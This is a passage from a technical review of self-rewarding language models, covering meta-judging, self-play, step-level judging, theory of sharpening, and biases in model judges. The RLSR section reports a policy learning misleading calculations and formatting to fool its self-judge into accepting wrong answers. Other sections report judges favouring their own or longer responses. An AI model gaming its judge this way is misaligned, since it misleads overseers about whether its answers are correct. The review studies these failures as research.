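The model may also have become better at judging. Its agreement with human rankings rose by three points over two rounds, although neither round included new judging examples. The test set had only 541 examples, so a gain this small is uncertain. Training on the human-ranked examples had already raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. When the researchers left those examples out, the model gave nearly every response a 4, so each round yielded only a few hundred usable pairs and the models improved much less.

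The loop also relied on outside models. Llama 2-Chat, which generated the prompts, was trained on over a million human annotations. Within each round, the researchers used Claude 2's judgments to decide when to stop training.

### Why adding top-scored answers didn't help

Yuan and colleagues also tried a method closer to RAFT. They added 11,254 responses that the model had scored 5 out of 5 to the original human-written examples and ran SFT on the mixture. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%. They couldn't find any version of this approach that helped, although training on preference pairs from the same kind of judge clearly did.

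A likely reason is that a perfect score of 5 from $M_1$ was only slightly better than picking at random for identifying the response people ranked highest. In the test set, 41.5% of the responses that $M_1$ gave a 5 were the ones people ranked highest, compared with about 35% of all responses, since each prompt had 2.85 responses on average.

A preference pair requires less accuracy from the judge. The judge only has to rank the best of four responses above the worst, and if it scores every answer to a prompt too generously, the error cancels out. DPO also uses the rejected response.

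The experiment selected responses by a fixed score, as ReST does, rather than by their rank within each prompt, so its result doesn't rule out RAFT with a self-judge.

### Judging the judgments

Self-rewarding trains the model directly on better and worse answers, but not on better and worse judgments. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds training on judgments. The same model takes a third role, as meta-judge, and compares judgments it wrote earlier.

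The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. After supervised fine-tuning on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples, the model went through four rounds of training with 5,000 prompts each. It wrote seven responses to every prompt and judged each response eleven times.

To make a training pair of judgments, a program picks the response whose eleven scores vary most, since the judge is least certain about it. The program gives the meta-judge two of these judgments, along with the prompt, the response and the scoring rules, and the meta-judge chooses the more accurate one. For example, if a user asks for a vegetarian dinner and the response is a chicken recipe, the meta-judge should choose a judgment that gives the recipe 1 point because it contains chicken over one that gives it 4 points for clear instructions.

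Eleven judgments form 55 pairs, and the meta-judge compares each pair in both orders because the order can affect its choice. The wins and losses determine an Elo rating for each judgment, using the same formula as Bradley–Terry reward models. DPO then trains the model to prefer the highest-rated judgment to the lowest-rated one. Only the first two rounds included this training on judgments. Later rounds used only pairs of answers, partly because the meta-judge increasingly chose whichever judgment came first.

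They also changed how the program chooses pairs of answers, to stop the answers from growing longer. Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest average scores among the seven responses. The program picks the shortest response that scores at least

$$S_{\max} - \rho\,(S_{\max} - S_{\min})$$

as the preferred one, and the longest response that scores at most $S_{\min} + \rho\,(S_{\max} - S_{\min})$ as the rejected one. With scores from 2.8 to 4.8 and $\rho = 0.4$, every response scoring 4.0 or more counts as good enough to win. A short answer scoring 4.2 would beat a long one scoring 4.8. Setting $\rho$ to 0 restores the original rule.

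The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after a statistical correction for length. The untrained model scored 22.9%, and SFT on the judging examples raised this to 25.5%.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding with length control | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Meta-rewarding | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The score rose from 22.9% to 39.4% while answers stayed at about 2,000 characters, so longer answers don't explain the gain. Self-rewarding with length control, which doesn't use the meta-judge, accounts for 12.6 of the 16.5 points. The version with the meta-judge scored only 0.6 points higher after the third round and 4.0 points higher after the fourth, when the researchers were no longer training the judge. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, the final scores were 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it,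 a difference within the margin of error.

The evidence that the judge improved is also weak. Its agreement with human rankings was 62.8% at the start, 66.6% after two rounds and 63.0% after four. Its agreement with GPT-4 rose more on the pairs that the judge had selected, from 55.8% to 64.5%, but ordinary self-rewarding reached 64.4%. GPT-4 also judged the answers on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. These results show that the model learned to write answers GPT-4 prefers, but they can't show whether people would prefer them too or whether they were more accurate.

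Later work has looked for better ways to choose between judgments. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) describes a method called Self-Rationalization, which can also use known correct scores or a majority vote to choose the preferred judgment. The paper lists biases shared by the judge and the meta-judge as an unsolved problem.

### Self-play without a judge

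Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), from 2024, compares the model's answers with human-written ones and doesn't ask the model to judge them. For each prompt, the previous version of the model writes an answer, and training treats the human answer as preferred and the model's as rejected. The updated model then writes the rejected answers for the next round.

SPIN's loss is essentially the DPO loss with the previous model as the reference policy. For each pair, let

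$$z = \beta\,[h(y_{\text{human}}) - h(y_{\text{model}})]$$

where $h$ is again the logarithm of the ratio between a response's new probability and its old one. The loss is $-\log \sigma(z)$. Every round starts with $z = 0$ and a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69. If human answers differ recognizably from the model's, training can lower the loss by making the human kind more likely.

Suppose the two kinds of answer eventually come from the same distribution. Then any pair of answers is just as likely to occur with the roles reversed, so the average loss for the two orders is

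$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log\sigma(z) - \log\sigma(-z)\big]$$

This is smallest at $z = 0$, so the best policy is the one the model already has, and training stops making progress. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that SPIN provably converges to the distribution of its human data.

SPIN can't reward a bad answer just because a judge likes it, but its training target can't be better than the human-written examples. Yuan and colleagues point out this limit and note that SPIN needs a human answer to every prompt. The SPIN experiments mainly used benchmarks with known answers, which can show that the model became more accurate, but any gain reflects the human answers as well as the self-play.

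### Judging one step at a time

Self-rewarding worked poorly for mathematics, perhaps because scoring a whole solution is too difficult. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, checked this with GPT-4o as the judge. It agreed with people 32% of the time when scoring complete solutions and 88% of the time when comparing two possible next steps.

The method therefore has the model judge its work one step at a time. At each point in a solution, the model writes six candidates for the next step and compares them in pairs. A candidate gets one point for every other candidate it beats. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the next step and forms a DPO pair with the lowest-scoring one. If all six tie, the program goes back a step and tries again. After the solution is complete, DPO trains the model on these pairs, each with the problem and all earlier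 steps as context.

Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, using three rounds of DPO on 400, 800 and 1,200 problems. They measured accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks with known answers. The larger model's average rose from 55.9% to 60.6% with their method and fell from 57.1% to 55.8% with ordinary self-rewarding. The smaller model's average rose from 51.3% to 55.7% with their method and from 51.9% to 53.1% with ordinary self-rewarding.

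The benchmarks have known answers, so these results are stronger evidence of better reasoning than a win rate from GPT-4, but a few problems can change the averages a lot. Two of the six benchmarks are competitions with just 30 and 40 problems. The larger model solved eight more of these problems than before, which accounts for about 80% of its average gain. Its accuracy on MATH rose by only one point. The smaller model's result is more convincing because its accuracy on MATH rose by 3.8 points, compared with 1.2 for ordinary self-rewarding.

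The model's judging ability came mostly from other models. The researchers used OpenAI's o1 and a reward model trained on step-by-step correctness labels to create about 4,200 judging examples. Training on these examples raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy as a judge from 57.2% to 92.8%, and after three rounds of self-rewarding it was 92.2%. The test labels also came from o1 and the same reward model, so these figures measure agreement with those two models rather than with mathematicians. The policy still improved during the self-rewarding rounds, so a good judge can apparently be useful for several rounds without getting better.

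### When the model also writes the problems

*Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) applies self-judging to GRPO in a method known as RLSR. The policy is Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge is a frozen copy of the same model from before training. The judge receives the problem and the final answer, but not the reasoning or a reference answer, and outputs only whether the answer is right.

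Simonds and colleagues first used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 2, 3, 5 and 7 can make 19 as $(7 \times 3) - 2$. A solution is easier to check than to find. They tested four judging prompts and used a program to track the true success rate. With three of the prompts, the policy learned to use misleading calculations and formatting to get the judge to accept wrong answers. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, the policy improved by about 20%, similar to its improvement when the program supplied the reward.

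With one of the four prompts, self-judging therefore worked as well as a verifier, but the researchers had a verifier to check which prompt worked. Developers without a verifier have the most reason to use self-judging, and they would have a harder time noticing that the other three prompts had failed.

On a set of simple integrals, the judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of right ones, and the policy still improved. If the errors are random, a right answer earns an average reward of about 0.9 and a wrong one about 0.1, so training still favors right answers, only more weakly. Systematic errors harm training far more, as the three failed Countdown prompts showed.

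In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B generated its own practice integrals, solved them and judged the solutions itself. The practice problems were variants of questions from the qualifying exam of the 2025 MIT Integration Bee, a calculus competition. After training, the model's score on the exam rose by 8 percentage points to 43%, slightly above GPT-4o's 42%. Simonds and colleagues checked the final answers by hand, because the untrained model often made formatting errors that an automatic checker would have counted as mathematical errors.

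This is direct evidence that a model can get better at solving problems without anyone giving it the answers. But the exam had only 20 problems, so a gain of 8 points is less than two problems, and the practice questions resembled the test. Progress later leveled off, which the researchers attribute to the frozen judge.

They got a larger gain by pairing a stronger policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, with GPT-4o as an outside judge. The policy's score on the same exam rose from 50% to 67%, while GPT-4o itself scored 42%. A judge can evidently help another model learn to solve problems that the judge can't solve itself.

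### Ten rounds with a judge that keeps learning

Most of these experiments ran for only three or four rounds. The strongest result from 2026 is in *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), where the models kept improving for ten rounds. A Challenger writes tasks, a Solver answers them, and a Judge scores the answers. The Challenger and Solver start as copies of the same model, Qwen3-4B-Base in the main experiments. The Judge is a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model that other researchers had already trained on preference data.

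In each round, the Challenger first trains with GRPO to write tasks on which the Solver scores badly, with penalties for repetitive or malformed tasks. The Solver then trains on the tasks where its scores vary most between attempts. Finally, the Judge trains on new preference pairs. If the Judge chose the winners itself, it would reinforce its own errors, so Chu and colleagues use two kinds of pair in which they expect to know the better answer in advance.

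- The Solver's answer beats the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver has trained to answer tasks.
- An answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of a task beats the Solver's direct answer to the whole task.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes an earlier use of this idea, called Self-Taught Evaluators. Researchers construct a better and a worse response to a prompt, have the judge compare them, and train it on its own reasoning whenever it picks the better one.

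An answer expected to be better may not be, so Chu and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compare the answers without using their labels. It preferred the Solver's answer to the Challenger's in 88% of pairs at first and about 66% later. It preferred the assembled answer only 21% of the time in the first round and less than half the time until the fourth, after which the figure rose to 70–80%. Many of the Judge's lessons in the first three rounds were therefore probably wrong.

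The system still improved. The table shows average scores for the 4-billion-parameter model. The first column covers mathematics, general reasoning and instructions that a program can check. The second covers writing and other open-ended tasks, which language models judged.

| Training | Known answers or program checks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
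| J-Zero with a frozen Judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

R-Zero, an earlier method that rewards the Solver for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, peaked after two rounds. J-Zero with a frozen Judge matched the full system for about three rounds and then leveled off, which fits the idea that a fixed judge eventually stops making useful distinctions.

The 9.5-point gain in the first column is the most persuasive result in this line of work, because it covers eleven benchmarks and doesn't depend on a model's preferences. But the frozen Judge accounts for more than 80% of it. Updating the Judge mattered more on open-ended tasks, where it added 4.4 of the 11.2 points, though the evidence there again consists of other models' judgments. Some of the gain may also reflect better formatting, since the starting model had no instruction training. Chaudhry's control, which rewarded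 a similar model just for stating an answer, showed how much formatting can matter.

J-Zero also isn't a pure case of a model judging itself, because its Judge is larger than the 4-billion-parameter Solver and started with information about what people prefer. Chu and colleagues leave for future work a version in which one model fills all three roles.

### Writing the scoring rules

*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that. One model, Qwen3-8B, writes both the answers and the scoring criteria for each prompt. A much smaller frozen model, Qwen3-1.7B, applies the criteria. To train Qwen3-8B to write criteria, the researchers take a recent answer and one from an earlier stage of training, and assume that the recent one is better. They reward criteria that widen the gap between the two scores.

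The criteria became more specific as training went on. For one geometry problem, they included the expected answer, an area of 144, so the small judge only had to look for that number. The larger model now did the hard part of judging, because it had to solve the problem to write the criteria.

After training, the model averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks, most of which have known answers. Training with criteria written by GPT-4.1 gave 66.7%, and training with criteria from an untrained Qwen3-8B gave 67.5%. Li and colleagues don't report the model's score before training in this comparison, so it shows which reward worked best but not how much any of them helped. The lead is also modest, since changing EvoLM's own settings produced averages from 66.5% to 69.5%. Assuming that recent answers are better is also risky, because if training had made them longer but no better, the criteria could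 have been rewarded for favoring length.

The worst result in the comparison, 59.7%, came from a frozen reward model in the same Skywork family as J-Zero's Judge. But that reward model was by far the best at ranking answers on a standard test for reward models, with 86.4% accuracy against 46.0% for EvoLM's criteria. Li and colleagues suspect overoptimization. That would fit J-Zero's results, where a frozen Skywork judge helped for a few rounds and then stopped. EvoLM's comparison used 500 training steps, while J-Zero's Solver trained for 150. The two experiments started from different models, though, so this explanation is tentative.

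Results also differ on how capable a judge has to be. *Grad2Reward* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on open-ended questions, including medical and scientific ones, and found that it did nearly as well judging itself as it did with judges of up to 30 billion parameters. In EvoLM, a 14-billion-parameter judge was no better than the one with 1.7 billion. Yet Simonds and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter judge was easy to fool and GPT-4o was not. This may be because EvoLM's judge checks an answer against specific criteria, whereas the RLSR judge has to determine on its own whether the answer is right, while the policy trains on whatever it accepts.

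## Theory: what a model can learn from its own judgments

Suppose a model writes answers, scores them itself and trains on the ones it prefers, with no answer key or outside judge. RLSR's policy improved on Countdown with only a frozen copy of itself as the judge. But by the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, processing data can't create new information. How, then, can a closed loop improve a model?

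Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that a model trained on its own judgments gains easier access to information it already has. For example, a model might fail to factor 8,051 on most attempts but easily confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. It can guess many times, check each guess and train on the one that passes. After training, it gives the factors at once, without having received any outside information. Huang and colleagues call this sharpening, which means shifting a model's probability toward the responses that the model itself scores highest.

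### Why a model rarely gives its own favorite answer

A prompted judge is too complicated for exact analysis, so the theorems use a much simpler self-reward, the log-probability of the response under the model before training:

$$r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

The highest-scoring response is then the model's most likely one, written $y^*(x)$. The model may need training to produce this response because generating text one token at a time often misses it. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After A, two endings are equally likely, so each complete response has probability 0.3. After B, only one ending is possible, so that response has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding (sampling at temperature 0) starts with A and misses the most likely response. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding $y^*(x)$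 for long responses is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning it is believed to have no fast general solution.

Huang and colleagues' main algorithm is one round of RAFT with this reward, so it fine-tunes on the most likely of $n$ responses to each prompt. A natural goal is to raise the probability of $y^*$ above one half. Each token of $y^*$ then has a probability above one half given the tokens before it, so greedy decoding will find $y^*$.

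### Coverage, and what exploration adds

Best-of-n can select $y^*$ only if it turns up among the samples, which takes about $1/p$ attempts when its probability is $p$. The coverage coefficient averages this cost over prompts:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

A few difficult prompts can dominate the average. If $y^*$ has probability 0.5 on 99% of prompts and one in a million on the rest, the coefficient is about 10,000. Long responses also raise the coefficient. If the most likely response has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, its total probability is about 1 in 38,000.

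Huang and colleagues proved that fine-tuning on best-of-n sharpens the model on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts after roughly $C_{\text{cov}}/\epsilon^2$ samples, multiplied by a factor for the complexity of the model class. In the worst case, no method that draws a fixed number of samples per prompt from the starting model can do much better. Adjusting the number of samples to each prompt reduces the total to about $C_{\text{cov}}/\epsilon$, which is a hundred times fewer when $\epsilon$ is 1%. They also proved versions with weaker coverage requirements, in which a response counts if it is nearly as likely as $y^*$.

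Reinforcement learning can avoid the dependence on coverage by exploring. XPO, the method Huang and colleagues analyze, updates the policy as it samples and adds a bonus for trying unfamiliar responses. This helps if a response provides information about others that the model hasn't sampled. In their example, a response's score is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, so learning the weights is enough to locate the best response. The number of samples grows polynomially with $d$, while best-of-n can need exponentially many. Real language models have no such list of known features, so the size of this advantage in practice is unclear. Reinforcement learning also has more trouble than best-of-n with near ties. Two responses with probabilities 0.30 and 0.29 differ in reward by only 0.03, but best-of-n picks the likelier one whenever both appear.

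### Does higher probability mean a better answer?

The theorems guarantee a more likely response, but only experiments can show whether accuracy improves. Huang and colleagues first tested selection without training, using seven models and six tasks in mathematics, logic and science. Choosing the most likely of 50 responses was more accurate than ordinary sampling at temperature 1 for every combination of model and task. For each task, it was also more accurate than greedy decoding with at least one model. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 samples.

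Drawing more samples sometimes reduced accuracy, partly because log-probability favors short responses. A 100-token answer with a probability of 0.9 per token scores −10.5, while a 300-token answer with 0.95 per token scores −15.4. The shorter answer ranks higher even though each of its tokens was less probable, and it may omit reasoning needed to solve the problem. Dividing the score by length, or choosing the most common final answer, generally improved accuracy more.

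They then fine-tuned on the most likely of 50 responses for four promising combinations of model and task. Compared with greedy decoding from the original model, Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose (in relative terms) by 19% on MATH, 12% on a set of logic puzzles and 2% on GSM8K. Mistral-7B gained 9% on MATH, with large variation between runs. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run after a search over training settings, so they probably overstate what a developer without the correct answers could achieve.

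### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, study models that judge their own answers in response to a prompt, and measure whether those verdicts contain anything useful. Their generation–verification gap is the accuracy of the responses that the judge accepts minus the accuracy of all the responses. For one prompt, let $u$ be 1 if a response is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $w$ be 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise. Then

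$$\text{gap} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[w u]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} - \mathbb{E}[u] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are correct, and it accepts 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it accepts 32 correct and 24 wrong ones, so 57.1% of the accepted answers are correct. The gap between this and the original 40% is 17.1 points. If the model accepted 60% of both kinds, the gap would be zero, and training on the accepted answers would teach it nothing about correctness. The relative gap divides the gap by the largest possible improvement, here 60 points, which gives 17.1/60, or about 0.29.

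To measure the gap, Song and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each prompt and had a model judge each one. The model either estimated the probability that a response was correct, gave a score with written reasoning, or compared responses in a knockout tournament. The researchers then used an answer key to measure how accurate the accepted responses were. Because this method involves no training, it separates the value of the judgments from other effects of fine-tuning. When they did train models, two Qwen-1.5 models improved by more than their gap in the first round, because fine-tuning also taught them to write answers in the required format.

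The gap was near zero on factual questions. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of Natural Questions correctly, and filtering by its own judgments changed that by less than 0.3 percentage points. Checking whether someone wrote a particular song takes much the same knowledge as naming the songwriter. This may be why Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop didn't improve factual recall.

Even when answers are easy to check in principle, a model has to check them reliably. A few simple rules are enough to check a finished four-by-four Sudoku grid. Qwen-2 72B solved 9% of these puzzles at first, and about 26% of the solutions it accepted were correct, but the 7-billion-parameter version had no gap. On mathematics, the smallest models had gaps of zero or less with nearly every method, though one well-chosen threshold gave Qwen-2 0.5B a gap of 3.4 points. With some judging prompts, the relative gap grew steadily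 with pretraining compute. These are old models, so their sizes are a poor guide to what current ones can check.

The gap also widened with a stronger judge and narrowed with a stronger policy, since better models make subtler mistakes. A frozen judge should therefore become less useful as the policy improves, which fits the plateaus in RLSR and J-Zero.

Song and colleagues still saw a plateau when they let the judge change with the policy. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for Qwen-1.5 models of every size from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Over the same rounds, the models became less likely to produce at least one correct answer in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the judge fails to recognize rare correct answers, so the model settles on common wrong ones.

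### Repeating the process

Huang and colleagues' theory keeps the self-reward fixed. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a loop in which the reward changes every round. In round $t$, the policy $\pi_t$ writes $m$ pairs of responses and scores each response by $\log \pi_t$. A variant of DPO then fits the next policy to the differences in score.

Their main quantity is the policy condition number, the expected inverse probability of the policy's most likely response:

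$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

This is the coverage coefficient, recalculated for each new policy. It equals 1 when the policy always gives the same response to a prompt, and it grows as the policy becomes less certain.

For a single round, Fu and colleagues proved that some problems defeat any self-rewarding algorithm. On these problems, the share of prompts where the new policy's top response has a probability of one half or less is at least about

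$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{m}}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose from. If $\kappa_0$ is as large as the number of pairs, one round can't reliably produce a confident policy.

For $T$ rounds, they proved an upper bound on the share of prompts where the final policy gives its top response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

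$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{m}}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{c}} + \frac{\sqrt{\kappa_0}}{(1+\sqrt{mc})^{(T-1)/2}}\right]$$

Here $c$ is the smallest probability that any round's policy gives to its top response on any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest difference in log-probability between a top response and its runner-up. Because of the factor $1/\sqrt{m}$, using four times as many pairs per round halves the bound. Fu and colleagues write $n$ for the number of pairs, so they call this a "$1/\sqrt{n}$ rate". The second term in the brackets reflects the starting model's influence and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With $c = 0.01$ and $m = 10{,}000$, it falls by a factor of 11 every two rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repetition lets self-rewarding overcome a poor starting model.

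The bound supports much less than that, because $c$ is a minimum over every round, including the start. This means $\kappa_0$ can never exceed $1/c$, so the fading term is never larger than the fixed term, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound. In the example, the bracketed expression is at most 20 after one round and 10.9 after three, and it never falls below 10. Defining $c$ over later rounds only would allow a larger fading term, but the theorem would then assume that later policies are reasonably confident, which is much of what it is meant to explain. Actual training could still improve faster than this upper bound suggests.

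### Confidence without correctness

The more basic limitation is that none of these sharpening theorems involves the correct answer. Huang and colleagues' target is the starting model's most likely response, and they treat its quality as an empirical question. The target in Fu and colleagues' bound is the final policy's own most likely response, so a policy that answered "0" to every math problem with complete certainty would count as a perfect success.

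If the reward is log-probability and the KL coefficient is $\beta$, the optimal policy after one round is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$. When $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. For example, suppose the model has three possible responses to a question and slightly favors a wrong one.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
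|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Right answer | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Another wrong answer | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | Under 0.01 |
| Condition number | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The condition number improves every round while the probability of the right answer shrinks toward zero. Updating the reward each round also speeds this up. After $t$ rounds, it raises the original probabilities to the power $2^t$, whereas a reward fixed at the starting model's log-probability would raise them only to the power $t+1$. After ten rounds, the powers are 1,024 and 11.

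This can still raise average accuracy. Suppose the model initially gives the right answer a probability of 0.50 on 60% of questions. On the other 40%, it gives the right answer 0.30 and a wrong answer 0.50. Accuracy rises from 42% to 49% after one round and 56% after two, and approaches 60% with further rounds. But the model originally had a fair chance of solving any question in a few attempts, and it eventually becomes almost certain to fail 40% of them. The models in Song and colleagues' experiments showed a similar trade-off.

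*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) extends this conclusion to a wider family of rewards that a model derives from its own confidence or from agreement among its samples. These rewards all sharpen the model's starting distribution, so they help the model where its confidence matches correctness and harm it otherwise.

### Voting for the most common answer

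Majority voting, the basis of R-Zero's reward, fixes one weakness of log-probability. A model might have 60 different ways to write a correct solution, each with probability 0.01, and one short wrong response with probability 0.02. The most likely response is wrong, although 60% of the model's responses reach the right answer. Majority voting counts all the solutions that end in the same answer together, so it favors the right answer here.

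Rewarding agreement with the majority doesn't help when the most common answer is wrong. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that this reward drives the probability of the policy's most common answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is correct. In their proof, only the most common answer earns a reward, so every training step makes it more likely, and the increase stops only when no other answer has any probability left.

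The proof assumes that each answer's probability can be adjusted separately, that the KL penalty is negligible, and that the policy's most probable answer wins each vote. The last assumption often fails when a vote has few samples. For example, if three answers have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the second wins 28% of three-sample votes with ties broken at random. Chance wins early in training could therefore make a correct answer the most probable one, or displace a correct answer that already was. Larger votes make such reversals rarer, which helps only if the most probable answer was correct at the start.

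Zhang and colleagues also prove that their own method, which rewards reasoning whose intermediate steps consistently point to its final answer, can increase the true reward. The theorem assumes, rather than proves, that the method ranks a good answer first and rarely mistakes bad reasoning for good. Its bound on training time is larger when the model starts out less likely to give the good answer.

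### Is log-probability a fair substitute for a judge?

In practice, self-rewarding models usually read an answer and write a verdict rather than look up the answer's probability. Huang and colleagues' framework allows the verdict to serve as the self-reward, but they didn't test prompted judges. Fu and colleagues call log-probability a "stylized" reward and cite work in which it beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks, but a good proxy for correctness may still behave differently from a judge.

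The most important difference is that a judge can rank another answer above the policy's most likely one. In the earlier question where the right answer starts at a probability of 0.30, suppose the judge gives it a reward of 1 and the wrong answers 0. With the same KL coefficient, the right answer's probability rises to 0.54 after one round and 0.76 after two. Log-probability could never produce this reversal, because it always ranks the most likely response first. A judge that rewards the wrong answers instead could just as easily lower the probability of a right answer that started as the most likely.

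The two rewards can also have opposite biases. Log-probability tends to favor short responses, while Yuan and colleagues' self-judge favored longer ones, and answers grew to more than twice their original length. Song and colleagues found that different ways of asking the same model for a verdict gave only weakly correlated scores, and that accepting just the responses that passed several checks usually worked better than using one check. For Qwen-2 72B, the gap was 2.1 to 2.5 points with each of three methods alone and 3.7 points with all three together.

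A judging prompt can also add outside information to the training loop. Yuan and colleagues' five-point scoring rules, for example, contain human decisions about what makes an answer good. The theorems about log-probability therefore can't determine whether a prompted judge will help. That depends on whether the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, including on questions the policy usually gets wrong.

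## Measurements of bias in model judges, and how training amplifies it

Unlike arithmetic problems, questions about how long an answer should be, how confident it should sound or which opinions it should favor have no answer key. Researchers can still test a judge for bias on these features by changing one of them while keeping the quality of two responses as equal as they can. If the score changes, the judge is biased toward or against that feature.

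### Position and length

Position bias is the easiest bias to measure. Researchers run each comparison with the two responses in both orders. If the verdict changes, position affected it. Averaging the two results removes most of the effect, and Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this for every pair they test in *Beyond the Surface*.

Shuffling the order of the responses keeps position bias from favoring any particular kind of response, so the bias only weakens the training signal. It does more harm when the position is part of the answer, as in multiple-choice questions. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on such questions, moving the correct option from A to B, C and D. Results varied by 2 to 28% with the position. A policy trained with a reward model that has this bias could learn to favor a particular letter.

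According to *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that model judges preferred long, wordy answers, and also their own. Fein and colleagues measured length bias in reward models with three answers to each GSM8K problem: a wrong one (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without length bias should rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

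The oldest of the five, based on DeBERTa, barely beat chance on the unpadded answers but usually picked the correct one once it was padded. Several newer reward models had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and apparently overcorrected.

The five models agreed more about tone, and all of them preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer was the hesitant one, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

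### Self-preference, or just a better answer?

To measure self-preference, we can compare how often a judge picks its own response over another model's with an independent estimate of how often its response is better. The estimate is necessary because a strong model should win most of these comparisons even without bias.

Chen and colleagues took that estimate from a panel of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, none of which had written any of the responses. The panel agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs. In one matchup, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own responses a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while Llama gave Qwen's responses 50.0%. The panel gave them 54.5%, so by its estimate Qwen slightly underrated its own responses, although comparing only Qwen's and Llama's judgments would have suggested self-preference.

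Small models overrated themselves far more than large ones did, but poor judging alone could produce this result. Judging itself against the same Llama model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct gave itself a win rate 41.7 percentage points higher than the panel did, compared with 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. A judge that picks winners at random gives itself half of the wins. If it deserves only one in twenty, its win rate is 45 points too high, even though it has no preference for its own answers.

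Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two. They took prompts on which the judge's own response was the worse of two, according to an answer key or a panel of other models, and replaced the judge's response with another model's response that had also lost to the same opponent. They measured self-preference as the judge's probability of picking its own losing response minus its probability of picking the substitute.

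In reproductions of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in total, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured the old way remained under this test. On a set of open-ended prompts, Qwen2.5-0.5B picked its own losing response 49.8% of the time and the substitutes just as often, so it was effectively choosing at random.

Some of the remaining bias is large. On MMLU questions that Llama-3.3-70B had answered incorrectly, it picked its own answer 65.4% of the time, 23.3 points more often than it picked other models' wrong answers. For Qwen2.5-72B the excess was 19.3 points. These figures come from only 58 and 50 questions, but larger models tended to show more self-preference in this test, the reverse of Chen and colleagues' finding. The two results are compatible. Large models judge better overall and give fewer bad answers, which lowers their average bias across all comparisons, while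 Roytburg and colleagues looked only at the bad answers, which a self-judge most needs to catch.

Distinguishing a judge's self-preference from a justified preference for its own responses requires an independent verdict on which response is better, and other models' losing responses to the same prompts. The comparison is still imperfect, because two losing responses can be bad in different ways, and on open-ended tasks the independent verdict comes from models with their own biases.

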